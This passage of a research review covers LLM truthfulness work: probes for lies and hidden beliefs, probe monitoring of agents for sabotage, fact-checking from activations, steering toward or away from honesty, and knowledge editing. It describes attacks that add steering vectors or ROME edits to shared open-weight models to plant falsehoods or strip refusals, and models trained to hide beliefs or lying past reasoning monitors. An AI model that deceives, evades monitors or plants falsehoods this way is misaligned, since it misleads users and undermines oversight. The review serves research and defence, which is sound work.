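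The results were much worse for 13 models that the researchers had trained to hide something. One of these models assumed that every user was female. When it translated a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it used feminine endings, and its written reasoning mentioned the user's gender, but it denied knowing the gender when asked directly. On the trained models, the Goldowsky-Dill method's score fell from 0.85 to 0.52 and the new probe's fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

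The first of these drops partly reflects a badly placed threshold. The method's AUROC was still 0.75, so it ranked lies above honest answers more often than not, but a threshold set on ordinary conversations no longer separated them. A language model that read the hidden-behaviour models' written reasoning did best, with an AUROC of 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

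They had to select examples this way because nobody can tell whether a statement is a lie without knowing what the model believes. A model trained to deny a fact may have stopped believing it, or may have learned to repeat the denial without believing anything either way. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that earlier studies had used as liars and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Flaws in the tests may therefore explain some of the earlier failures and successes of lie detectors.

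Probes may also learn to detect an instruction to lie. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector separated instructed lies from truthful answers with AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00. Its AUROCs were only 0.53 to 0.72 on lies that the model told without being instructed to. A company monitoring its own chatbot would care most about these uninstructed lies.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for other things that probes might be tracking. In one test, they asked a model for 7 + 6 and told it to put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, 13, appeared in round brackets, while the wrong answer, 11, was in square ones. A probe that tracks obedience would prefer the wrong answer. Two further tests made false answers more likely than true ones, or gave the model's character a false belief.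 All eight earlier probes that they examined failed at least one of the three tests.

Many of the eight also failed when a model played a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, especially when the true and false answers followed the same character prompt. Whether a model lies when it speaks in character depends on how lying is defined, so the same probe can look reliable or broken depending on the definition. von Klinski and colleagues measure lies against what the default assistant would say, since users see the same falsehood either way. Cooney and colleagues warn that a role-play prompt may lead the model to sincerely adopt the character's belief, in which case its answer would not be a lie. Better training examples seem to help. A simple linear probe trained on elementary facts, including answers that broke an instruction, performed best overall in the character and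 confounder tests.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report the strongest recent results in *Telling FIBS*. They assembled 163,016 conversations, half of them containing a statement that contradicts something the model had good reason to treat as true. They also built a larger probe that combines activations from six layers and many tokens. In one test, two models each denied having a particular hidden goal. Only one of them had the goal, so nobody could have told from the text alone which one was lying. The probe had an AUROC of 0.995 and caught 94% of the lies with 3% false alarms.

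Cooney and colleagues' probes had done badly on this kind of test, but that does not show that the information was missing from the activations. More varied training data and larger probes both seem to matter. However, Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that most of their training conversations are artificial, and researchers deliberately created the hidden goals. A model that learned to deceive during ordinary training might represent its lies differently.

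They also used their probes to monitor AI agents for sabotage. After each action, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". On one set of tasks, the probe's AUROC was 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The improvement is small, but running the probe takes far less compute than running a second large model.

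*AgentDecept* (2026) shows how much the choice of threshold matters for agents. Its probe for falsified statements had an AUROC of 0.979, yet it caught only 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a false-alarm rate of 2%, and 18.9% at a rate of 1%. The researchers replayed runs by Google's Gemini through a smaller open-weight model and read that model's activations. The probe therefore detected how the smaller model represented Gemini's behaviour and had no access to what Gemini itself treated as true.

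### Claims that other people wrote

In *Latent Fact-Checking*, Barcelos, Parraga and colleagues (2026) tried to judge circulating claims from the activations of 11 models with up to 12 billion weights. They made two copies of each training claim, one ending with the verdict "true" and the other with "false", and used the average difference in activations between the copies as a misinformation direction. A small classifier then judged new claims by how far their activations lay along this direction.

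The claims came from three collections of professional fact-checks. On two of them, the method was usually more accurate than asking the same model for a verdict. The gains were large for small models, with accuracy rising from 57% to 79% in one case. But each collection supplied only 100 test claims, so an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and many of the smaller gains could be due to chance.

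On the third collection, AVeriTeC, the larger models gained little or nothing from the new method. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model was right 69% of the time with it and 72% when simply asked. AVeriTeC's verdicts rest on evidence that fact-checkers found on the web. A claim can sound plausible until someone finds the document that refutes it. Barcelos and colleagues argue that activations for the claim alone can't supply that evidence.

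Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, compared internal signals with search more directly. Their method, INTRA, scores a claim separately at each of the middle layers and combines the scores. They trained it on one set of claims about people and things of varying popularity, then tested it on nine datasets. The search-based alternative gave the same model the top five web results before asking for its verdict. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B:

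| Claims | INTRA | Asking the model | Asking with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which country a city is in | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| X-Fact, in 25 languages | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Average of all nine datasets | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Although the two methods tied on average, INTRA did well on simple sentences that researchers had generated from templates, while search was better on claims that people had actually made and professionals had checked. Across the three models that Vazhentsev and colleagues tested, search also had the higher average, 0.775 to 0.733.

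*ClaimCheck* (2025) also suggests that searching for evidence helps. Its system, which uses small language models and live web search, was right on 76.4% of AVeriTeC claims, while three models without evidence, including GPT-4o, were right on 47% to 53%. These studies used fairly small or old models, and a stronger model may know more. In Vazhentsev and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 without search scored 0.77 on AVeriTeC, slightly higher than the small Llama model with search. But GPT-4.1 may have been trained on some of the published fact-checks, which would not help it with a new rumour.

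Checking a claim with internal signals takes about 0.06 seconds, compared with 0.95 for search. One compromise is to search only when the model seems unsure. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) describes a system that gives a verdict immediately when the model is confident and its reasoning is consistent, and uses other strategies for the rest. This saves searches, but the system would skip the search when a model is confident about something false.

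### What the model does not know

All these detectors depend on what a model represents as true. When the model is wrong, lie detectors can still work and hallucination detectors can still use signs of uncertainty, but detectors that check other people's claims repeat the model's mistakes.

Some of these mistakes come from gaps in the training data. INTRA scores 0.57, close to guessing, on X-Fact, which covers many languages that have less text online than English. Others come from facts that have changed. If a country elects a new president after a model's training ends, a probe may label a correct report of the result as false and an outdated claim as true. A probe can also pick up common myths from the model, and *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) warns that it can pick up the model's cultural and ideological biases.

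Breaking news should be the hardest case, since the training data can't contain an event that has only just happened. The studies of claim-checking did not test this separately. The closest evidence comes from AVeriTeC, but its claims are older and might have been in a model's training data. A probe could still detect that a breaking story contradicts something well established, or that the model doesn't represent it as either true or false. Deciding whether the story is true requires new evidence.

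### How many flags would be right?

Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms if false claims are rare. Suppose a platform screens 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. A detector that catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones would flag 40 false claims and about 48 true ones. Fewer than half of its flags would be right, and it would miss ten false claims. In general:

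share of flags that are right = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

In this formula, p is the share of claims that are false, r is the share of false claims the detector catches, and f is the share of true claims it wrongly flags. The same detector's flags would be right 94% of the time if half the claims were false, as in many test sets, but only 1.6% of the time if one claim in 1,000 were false. Lies by AI agents may be closer to the second case, since models rarely deceive anyone spontaneously in ordinary use.

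The next table applies the formula to published detectors, assuming that 5% of the items they screen are false.

| Detector | Caught | False alarms | Flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeso and colleagues, long factual answers | 72% | 10% | 28% |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, as first reported | 96% | 1% | 83% |
| The same probe, as corrected by Cooney and colleagues | 73% | 1% | 79% |
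| Hollinsworth and colleagues, denials of a hidden goal | 94% | 3% | 62% |
| *AgentDecept*, looser threshold | 57% | 2% | 60% |
| *AgentDecept*, stricter threshold | 19% | 1% | 50% |

The detectors were tested in different ways, so the table is not a ranking. The figures for *AgentDecept* are also too favourable. It measured false alarms per turn but detections per run, and an honest run with many turns has many chances to set off a false alarm.

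The usefulness of such a detector depends on how people act on its flags. Deleting every flagged post would remove many true ones. Sending flagged claims to a human or a search system for checking would be more sensible. In the example above, this would reduce the number of claims to check from 1,000 to about 88, though the ten false claims that the detector missed would still get through.

In 2025, Obeso and colleagues judged their probes too unreliable for production. Hollinsworth and colleagues mention production systems that use activation probes, but do not say what those probes detect. None of these studies identifies a deployed product that uses a probe to catch hallucinations, lies or misinformation, although a company could use one without announcing it.

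## Can steering make a model more truthful, and can it be reversed?

The argument's third and fourth premises are that writing to the truth signal changes what a model asserts, and that an attacker can reverse the change. The main uncertainty is how the model's answers respond. A model can score higher on a truthfulness test by giving noncommittal answers, or lower by becoming incoherent, and neither change would be much use to a developer or an attacker.

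### Inference-time intervention

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to close a gap between what LLaMA-7B, a small open-weight model, seemed to represent and what it wrote. On TruthfulQA, the 817-question test of common misconceptions, probes judged whether answers were true about 40 percentage points more accurately than the model answered the questions. Part of that gap exists because the probes had an easier task, since guessing between true and false is right about half the time. But the gap suggested that pushing the model's activations towards truth might improve its answers.

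They applied the push to attention heads. Each attention module contains several heads, which work in parallel and each produce a short list of numbers. The model converts these lists to full length and adds them to the running total. Li and colleagues trained a separate probe on every head to tell true answers from false ones. Many heads did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3% accuracy. The researchers ranked the heads by accuracy and kept the top 48. For each of these, they found the direction from the average output for false answers to the average output for true ones. Whenever the model wrote a token, they shifted the chosen heads along their directions. The attention part of a layer then became:

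x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + Σ Q_h (a_h + α σ_h θ_h)

Here x is the running total, and the sum covers all the heads in the layer. Each head's normal output is a_h, and the matrix Q_h converts it to the same length as x. The truth direction θ_h has length 1, σ_h measures how much the head's output normally varies along that direction, and α sets the strength of the push. The added term is zero for heads outside the top 48. If a head's output normally varies by 0.2 along its direction, an α of 5 shifts it by 1.

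TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as a true answer, so its main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones. Steering raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that follows instructions, and from 51.5% to 74.0% for Vicuna, a similar model.

Steering reduced helpfulness more in Vicuna than in Alpaca. The share of informative answers, calculated by dividing the main score by the share of true answers, fell from about 99% to 98% for Alpaca and from about 93% to 84% for Vicuna. After steering, Vicuna gave true answers 88.6% of the time, partly because it declined to answer more often. As Li and colleagues steered LLaMA-7B more strongly, the main score rose and then fell, and the model replied "I have no comment" to more questions.

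The effect of steering on LLaMA-7B also depended on the direction used. The model scored 30.5% without steering and 31.2% with a random direction, so the improvement did not come from simply disturbing the model. The direction from a trained classifier gave 34.8%, and the difference between the two averages gave 42.3%. The classifier's direction best separates true answers from false ones, but it was much less effective at changing what the model wrote.

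Prompting worked better than steering. LLaMA-7B scored 49.5% when the prompt included sample questions with truthful answers, compared with 43.5% when it was steered using the same small share of the test. Using both gave 51.4%. Steering also helped a little on three other tests without further adjustment. For example, accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on questions that people had typed into Google, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a broad exam.

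Newer methods seem to reduce helpfulness less. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) describes a method that raised Llama-3-8B's main TruthfulQA score by about 17%, while more than 96% of the answers remained informative. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) also reports gains for Llama-3-8B and a small Gemma model, with little change on general tests. Its results are less certain because it used only 81 questions, some to build the steering vector and the rest to test it.

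### Steering towards honesty

TruthfulQA measures factual accuracy, so a model that has learned a myth as fact can fail it without lying. The MASK benchmark, which pressures models to lie, is a better test of whether steering makes a model report what it treats as true.

Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, steered seven open-weight models on MASK. They collected activations for pairs of honest and dishonest prompts, and found the direction in each layer along which the pairs differed most. Many earlier methods pushed at a single layer. Góral and colleagues spread the push across all layers, with the strength at layer ℓ given by a bell curve:

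strength(ℓ) = exp(−(ℓ − μ)² / 2w²)

The curve peaks at the middle layer, μ, and w sets its width. The push falls to about 61% of its full strength w layers from the middle.

Llama-3.1-8B's honesty score rose from 20.8 to 38.0 with this method. Three of the other models show how much the choice of layers can matter:

| Model | No steering | Steering at one layer | Steering across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
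| Mistral-7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |

Steering at one layer worked best for Mistral but made both Qwen models less honest, even though the researchers had searched for the best layer and strength. They chose these settings using a quarter of MASK and then reported scores on all of it, which may slightly inflate the results.

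Steering produced larger gains in a larger model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested three steering methods on Llama-3.3-70B, which was honest in 53.6% of MASK cases without steering and in 75.5% to 81.2% with it. The model improved most when it was under pressure to contradict a well-known fact or one given in the prompt. The gains were smaller in less familiar scenarios, such as those about statistics.

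A method that raises honesty from 54% to 81% still leaves many dishonest answers. Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025), in *But what is your honest answer?*, argue that steering is therefore better suited to evaluation, because a deployed method has to work on every input. They prompted a small Gemma model to give manipulative advice, for example by implying expertise it did not have, and then steered it to write a more honest version. They showed both versions to a second model as judge. GPT-4.1's AUROC for detecting manipulation rose from 0.893 to 0.946 when it had the honest version for comparison.

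Eshuijs and colleagues also argue that failed steering does no harm here, since the steered text serves only as a reference. Their results partly contradict this. The smallest judge they tried became worse at detecting manipulation when it saw the steered version (0.813 to 0.730). GPT-4.1 became worse at detecting flattery, which it had detected well without help (0.957 to 0.907).

### Side effects

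A steering vector usually carries more than the property that researchers wanted to change. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, applied five steering methods to three small models, choosing one target at a time, such as reducing hallucinations. They then tested the steered models on 17 datasets, including tests of bias, flattery, reasoning and political views. They call the overall size of the side effects entanglement:

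entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)²)

The average covers every test outside the target. Squaring the changes stops rises and falls from cancelling out. If one score rises by 6 points and another falls by 8, the average change is −1, but the entanglement is about 7.1.

Steering against hallucination gave modest and inconsistent results. Two of the methods made Llama-3.1-8B about 50% more accurate on questions where models often invent answers, but steering had little effect on Gemma and Qwen. In Gemma, four of the five methods had a negative ratio of effectiveness to entanglement. Entanglement can't be negative, so these methods must have made hallucination worse overall.

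The side effects were hard to predict. Steering against answers that contradict a source text made Gemma agree more often with left-leaning opinions and Llama more often with right-leaning ones. Siu and colleagues also tried conditional steering, which steers the model only on prompts that resemble the target. This usually reduced the side effects, but in one case it left Llama more biased and more willing to comply with harmful requests. Reasoning scores barely changed in any of the experiments, so a developer who checked only those would have missed most of the damage.

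### Probes as a training reward

Truth probes can also supply the reward when developers train a model. *Features as Rewards* describes how researchers at the company Goodfire did this with Gemma-3-12B. Probes flagged names, dates and other details that the model had probably invented. In a separate exchange, the model then decided whether to keep, withdraw or correct each detail. Other probes scored each decision, and reinforcement learning made highly scored decisions more likely. The scoring probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training could not raise its reward simply by changing its own activations.

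The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the trained model hallucinating less on its own. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made it more careful later in the same answer, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Without this training, the original model hallucinated about 31% less when the probes flagged its errors and the system inserted corrections. Most of the benefit therefore depends on running the probes alongside the model.

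The trained model made about as many checkable claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it didn't improve by making fewer claims. Scoring the first 300 training steps with the probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini 2.5 Pro check each decision with web searches. However, Gemini both labelled the probes' training examples and judged the final results, so the probes may have learned some of its mistakes without this lowering their measured performance.

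Training a model on a signal can make that signal unreliable for monitoring. However, in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that newly trained probes could usually recover the signal in tests on sycophancy, cheating and harmful content.

### Subtracting the direction

In the earlier two-number example, the truth direction was (2, 0), the midpoint was (1, 1), and a claim with activations (1.6, 0.7) had a score of 1.2. Subtracting the direction moves the activations to (−0.4, 0.7). These differ from the midpoint by (−1.4, −0.3), so the new score is 2 × (−1.4) + 0 × (−0.3) = −2.8, and the probe labels the claim false. Adding the direction would have raised the score by the same amount, to 5.2. In general:

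score(h + αd) = score(h) + α (d · d)

In this example d · d is 4, so the score rises or falls by 4 for each unit of α. The score must change because the probe and the push use the same direction, but the model's answer may stay the same.

Ying and colleagues measured the effect on a small Llama model's answers to 1,024 factual questions. They compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. The average changes in the odds were small. For the general truth direction, the odds fell by an average of 7%. If a model were twice as likely to give the correct answer as the wrong one, a fall of that size would reduce the odds from 2 to about 1.9, and the correct answer would remain more likely.

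The changes were larger, around 10%, on questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, and close to zero where it favoured the wrong one. Ying and colleagues concluded that their interventions shifted the model's confidence without reliably changing its answers.

The honesty gains on MASK were much larger than this, possibly because its prompts pressure the model to lie. Steering then only has to change whether the model lies under that pressure, which may be easier than changing which of two names it favours as the answer to a factual question.

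Steering an honest model towards dishonesty does not always work either. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), researchers compared honest models with models trained to give wrong answers, and added the difference to the honest ones. Their first trial had negligible or inconsistent effects across model families, and they recalibrated the steering before their main experiment.

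### An attack on truthfulness

Wang and Shu (2024), in *Trojan Activation Attack*, studied an attacker who can download an open-weight model but can't afford to retrain it. The attacker adds a harmful steering vector, then shares the altered model or offers it through an online service, where unsuspecting users send it ordinary prompts. Wang and Shu built their own vector from differences between the activations for better and worse answers, rather than reversing an existing truth vector.

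Llama 2 and Vicuna each answered TruthfulQA questions in two formats, open-ended and a choice between two answers. Across the four tests, the share of answers that were both true and informative fell by an average of 10.68 percentage points.

This score can fall because a model gives more false answers, or because it stops giving informative ones. Subtracting the true and informative answers from all the informative ones leaves those that were informative but false. The last column of this table shows the result, calculated before rounding:

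| Test | True and informative | Informative | Informative but false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, open questions | 65.5% → 55.3% | 73.9% → 69.9% | 8.5% → 14.6% |
| Llama 2, two options | 65.1% → 54.1% | 72.1% → 71.5% | 7.0% → 17.4% |
| Vicuna, open questions | 29.4% → 25.2% | 46.6% → 41.6% | 17.3% → 16.4% |
| Vicuna, two options | 25.2% → 7.8% | 55.2% → 8.0% | 30.0% → 0.1% |

The attack made Llama 2 give more false answers, which account for about 60% of the fall on open questions and nearly all of it when the model chose between two options. Roughly four in five of its answers were still true after the attack, including those that said nothing useful.

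Vicuna's share of informative but false answers, by contrast, fell slightly on open questions. With two options, Vicuna had the largest drop of the four tests, but only because it almost stopped giving informative answers. The average of 10.68 points therefore combines results from one model that stated more falsehoods and from Vicuna, which mainly became less useful.

Wang and Shu found similar falls, of 10.0 to 11.6 points, in versions of Llama 2 with 13 and 70 billion weights, so larger models were not better protected. The same kind of attack was far more effective at removing safeguards, reducing the rate at which the two smaller models refused toxic prompts by 59 points on average.

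### Inducing a reasoning model to lie

False answers on TruthfulQA do not show whether a steered model still represents the truth. Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025) examined this in *When Thinking LLMs Lie* using QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. They asked it yes-or-no questions with known answers, using a prompt that said it could choose to lie or be honest. The model never lied without steering, but with steering it lied in 40% of cases and broke the instructions in another 8%.

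In one example, the model was asked whether Nestlé is headquartered in Mexico. In its reasoning, it wrote that the headquarters are in Switzerland, treated the permission to lie as a hint that the user wanted a lie, and settled on "yes". In some other cases, the reasoning ended with the honest answer but the final reply was false. Someone who monitored only the written reasoning would have missed those lies.

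The prompt mentioned lying, and the model's reasoning referred to that, although the researchers describe this as deception without explicit prompts. The experiment shows that steering can make a model lie when the prompt already allows it, which is weaker evidence that steering would do so in ordinary conversations.

In a second experiment, the model played assistants with something to hide, such as a prison guard who smuggles contraband. Another model scored each reply from 0 for honest to 1 for deceptive. The average score was 0.70 without steering, 0.59 when the researchers steered towards honesty, and 0.83 when they reversed the same vector at the same strength. Steering therefore changed the score by almost the same amount in each direction. Telling the model to be honest worked better than steering, with an average score of 0.53.

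### Are the effects symmetrical?

That experiment is the most direct test of symmetry among these studies, but it covers one model, one strength and one judge. There are also mathematical reasons to expect symmetry only for small pushes. Let f be the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer against a particular wrong one. For a moderate push along d, a standard approximation is:

f(h + αd) ≈ f(h) + αb + α²c

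The number b measures how sensitive the answer is to the direction, and c measures how that sensitivity changes as the push gets larger. Reversing the push changes the sign of αb but not of α²c. When α is small, α² is much smaller, so opposite pushes have nearly opposite effects. If b is close to zero, neither push has much effect, even if the direction works well as a probe.

Suppose b is 0.5 and c is −0.1. Pushes of +1 and −1 then change f by +0.4 and −0.6. Pushes of +6 and −6 change it by −0.6 and −6.6, so a strong push in either direction makes the correct answer less likely. Similarly, Li and colleagues observed that scores rose under a gentle push towards truth and fell under a strong one.

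Attackers may have an advantage when steering is strong. A developer needs the model to stay fluent and informative, and steering can't supply a fact the model never learned. An attacker who only wants the model to be unreliable has neither limitation, since almost any damage reduces how many useful true answers it gives. But an attacker who wants people to believe the false answers also needs the model to stay fluent, so they face much the same limit as the developer.

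How researchers count uninformative answers can hide this difference. TruthfulQA's simplest measure counts a vague reply as true, which makes steering towards truth look more effective than it is. The combined measure counts the same reply as a failure, which makes an attack look more effective than it is. None of these studies made a fair comparison, which would steer the same model in both directions on the same factual questions and count confident false answers separately.

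### Making a model assert one chosen falsehood

A truth direction contains no information about which falsehood a model should state. If an attacker reversed one in a chatbot and a user asked what vaccines contain, the chatbot might become less likely to name the real ingredients. But the reversal would not make it more likely to answer "microchips" than "mercury", or than to produce a sentence that made no sense. Yes-or-no questions are an exception because they have only one wrong answer, which is why steering could produce a definite lie about Nestlé's headquarters.

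To be convincing, a falsehood also has to stay consistent when users reword the question or ask follow-ups, and the model's other answers have to stay normal. The vectors in these attacks, however, acted on every prompt. Users who already expected some mistakes might not notice that Llama 2's confident errors on TruthfulQA had risen from about 8% to 16%, but anyone who reran the test would. Conditional steering could limit the change to certain topics, but it still would not determine the content of the model's answers about them.

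Making a model less truthful in general could harm people. A medical chatbot that gave twice as many wrong answers would endanger patients, whichever answers were wrong. But this would be a poor way to spread a particular claim. An attacker who wants to do that needs a method that takes the claim as an input, such as knowledge editing.

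## Can editing stored facts correct a model, or plant a falsehood?

In knowledge editing, the editor names a subject, a relation and a new object, such as "the Space Needle", "is in" and "Paris", and the method changes the model so that it completes the sentence that way. The same procedure can update the name of a prime minister or plant a rumour, and no step checks whether the new object is correct.

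### How ROME finds and rewrites a fact

ROME is short for Rank-One Model Editing. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for the activations that a model needs in order to recall a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model receives the normal prompt and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record all its activations.
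2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The model loses track of what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but put one activation from the clean run back in its place. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that activation carried information about the fact.

Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. MLPs accounted for most of the effect at that position. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

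They then treated one of these MLPs as a store of keys and values. An MLP contains two matrices, and the second, W, does the looking up. The key k is the list of numbers that reaches W when the model reads the subject's name. The value is Wk, the list that W produces from it, which holds what the model recalls about the subject. ROME searches for a new value v that would make the model answer "Paris". The search also penalises changes to how the model completes "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats it as a tower. The last step is to change W so that the old key produces the new value:

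new W = W + u (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where u = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k) · k)

Here v − Wk is the gap between the new value and the old one, and C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes how keys usually vary. Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v. The added part is a rank-one matrix (a column of numbers multiplied by a row), which gives the method its name.

Under this formula, the edit also shifts the value of any other key q by u × ((C⁻¹k) · q), which is zero only if q does not overlap with k. Suppose keys have two entries, C has no effect, and W has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 3). The key (1, 0) then has the value (2, 0). To change that value to (0, 1), u must be (−2, 1), and the new rows are (0, 0) and (1, 3). The key (0, 1) still produces (0, 3). But the key (0.6, 0.8), which partly overlaps with the edited one, used to produce (1.2, 2.4) and now produces (0, 3). Editing a fact about the Space Needle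 could therefore disturb what the model recalls about other subjects with similar keys.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that edits generally worked no better in the layers where causal tracing located the fact. The paper tested 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, reproduces correctly. For each fact, it compared the causal tracing result at a layer with the success of an edit at the same layer. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero.

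Hase and colleagues found that the choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. ROME worked at nearly every layer they tested, with an average score of 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at all the others except the last. They also tried four variants of the editing task, and in one of them tracing correlated with success. Even in that variant, always choosing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose.

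This weakens one version of the dual-use worry, because a paper that only shows where a model stores a fact does little to help an attacker change it. Interpretability research still contributed to ROME. The idea that models store facts as keys and values led to an update that works, even if causal tracing does not explain why it works where it does.

### Correcting outdated facts

Editing corrects models less reliably than early tests suggested. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, put the typical reported success rate at about 96%. They then took ordinary quiz and search questions that three models had each got wrong, edited in the answers one at a time, and checked whether the edited model now answered correctly. On Llama-2-7b-chat, six editing methods averaged 38.5%. A refined version of ROME reached 58.5%, and simple fine-tuning, which retrains part of the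 model on the new answer, reached 61.1%.

Much of the gap came from how researchers had scored edits. The usual test feeds the model the correct answer token by token and checks each prediction, so one mistake can't lead to another. It also cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer. On Llama-3-8B, ROME scored 98.7% on this kind of test, but 69.1% when the model wrote its own answer and stopped by itself. Some edited models began with the right answer and then went wrong, such as one that repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over when asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics.

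Results were much worse when Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in a row. With ROME, each of the three models got about 0.1% of the edited facts right and failed nearly all the unrelated questions. A developer therefore can't fix thousands of outdated facts by applying ROME to each one in turn, but this limit doesn't affect an attacker who wants to plant a single falsehood.

Edits can also fail when a model reasons before it answers. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) tested realistic updates, such as new chief executives and government officials, on Qwen3-32B. They used invented people so that the model had no prior knowledge of them. ROME scored 90.3% when the model answered directly, but 37.7% when the question was reworded and 5.3% when the model reasoned step by step first. On questions that used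 the new fact as one step towards another answer, such as the name of the new prime minister's wife, it scored 3.0% without reasoning and 0.9% with it. These figures may understate how well ROME works, because the researchers edited all the facts together.

Other methods did far better on the same updates. With reasoning, ordinary fine-tuning scored 96.5% on the original questions and 83.5% on the multi-step ones. Gao and colleagues' method, which trains the model on questions that need the new fact as an intermediate step, scored 98.2% and 94.4%. Correcting a few outdated facts is therefore possible, but the methods that do it well are more like ordinary training than like editing a single stored fact.

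Several recent papers describe edited models that accept a new fact only superficially. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) calls this surface compliance. In an example from *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), a model states the edited fact, then retracts it and answers from its original knowledge. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) measures how often this happens, counting an edit as self-refuting if the model contradicts it in any of several answers. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) reports that edited models do much better on direct questions about an edit than on questions about facts that follow from it.

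*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) argues that many apparent successes in model editing rest on shortcuts, which link the subject to the new answer without changing the model's stored knowledge. It proposes asking the edited model whether the new claim is true or false, a test the model should fail if it has only learned to produce a particular word. A shortcut doesn't give a developer a real correction, but it may be enough for an attacker if most users ask the obvious question and read only the first line of the answer.

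### Planting falsehoods

In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who edits an open-weight model and shares it with users who do not know about the change, as in the PoisonGPT demonstration. They planted two kinds of falsehood in five models with 7 to 8 billion weights: common misconceptions, such as the claim that vaccines contain microchips, and specialist claims with rare technical terms from medicine, physics and other sciences, such as "Osteoblasts impede myelination".

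They asked three questions about each edit. For the vaccine claim, the direct question was "What do vaccines contain?", a reworded version asked what people claim vaccines contain, and a third question replaced "vaccines" with "immunizations". On Llama-3-8B, ROME raised the share of direct questions about common misconceptions that got the planted answer from 1% to 90%. After the edits, the model also gave the planted answer to 70% of the reworded questions and 72% of those that used a related term. For specialist claims, the three scores after editing were 52%, 47% and 29%.

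Chen and colleagues compared ROME with fine-tuning a single layer and with in-context editing. Each cell in this table gives the success rate on direct questions, first for common misconceptions and then for specialist claims:

| Model | ROME | Fine-tuning | In-context editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 90% / 52% | 88% / 67% | 76% / 60% |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 85% / 83% | 29% / 42% | 99% / 100% |
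| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 73% / 58% | 35% / 16% | 95% / 88% |
| Alpaca-7B | 45% / 53% | 78% / 68% | 94% / 96% |
| Vicuna-7B | 75% / 80% | 71% / 60% | 97% / 99% |

In-context editing beat ROME on four of the five models for common misconceptions and on all five for specialist claims. But it works only while the attacker controls the prompt, while a falsehood planted with ROME or fine-tuning is saved in the model file and copied with it. ROME did better than fine-tuning on average, though fine-tuning did better on Alpaca for both kinds of falsehood and on Llama-3-8B for specialist claims.

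Chen and colleagues concluded that specialist claims are harder to plant than common misconceptions. This was not consistently true on direct questions, where ROME planted specialist claims more successfully in Alpaca and Vicuna. The difference was much clearer when the question used a related term. On those questions, ROME's average success rate across the five models was about 50% for common misconceptions and 16% for specialist claims. A model may link "immunizations" to "vaccines" more strongly than it links a rare technical term to its synonyms, so a planted specialist claim may only affect answers to questions that use the same wording.

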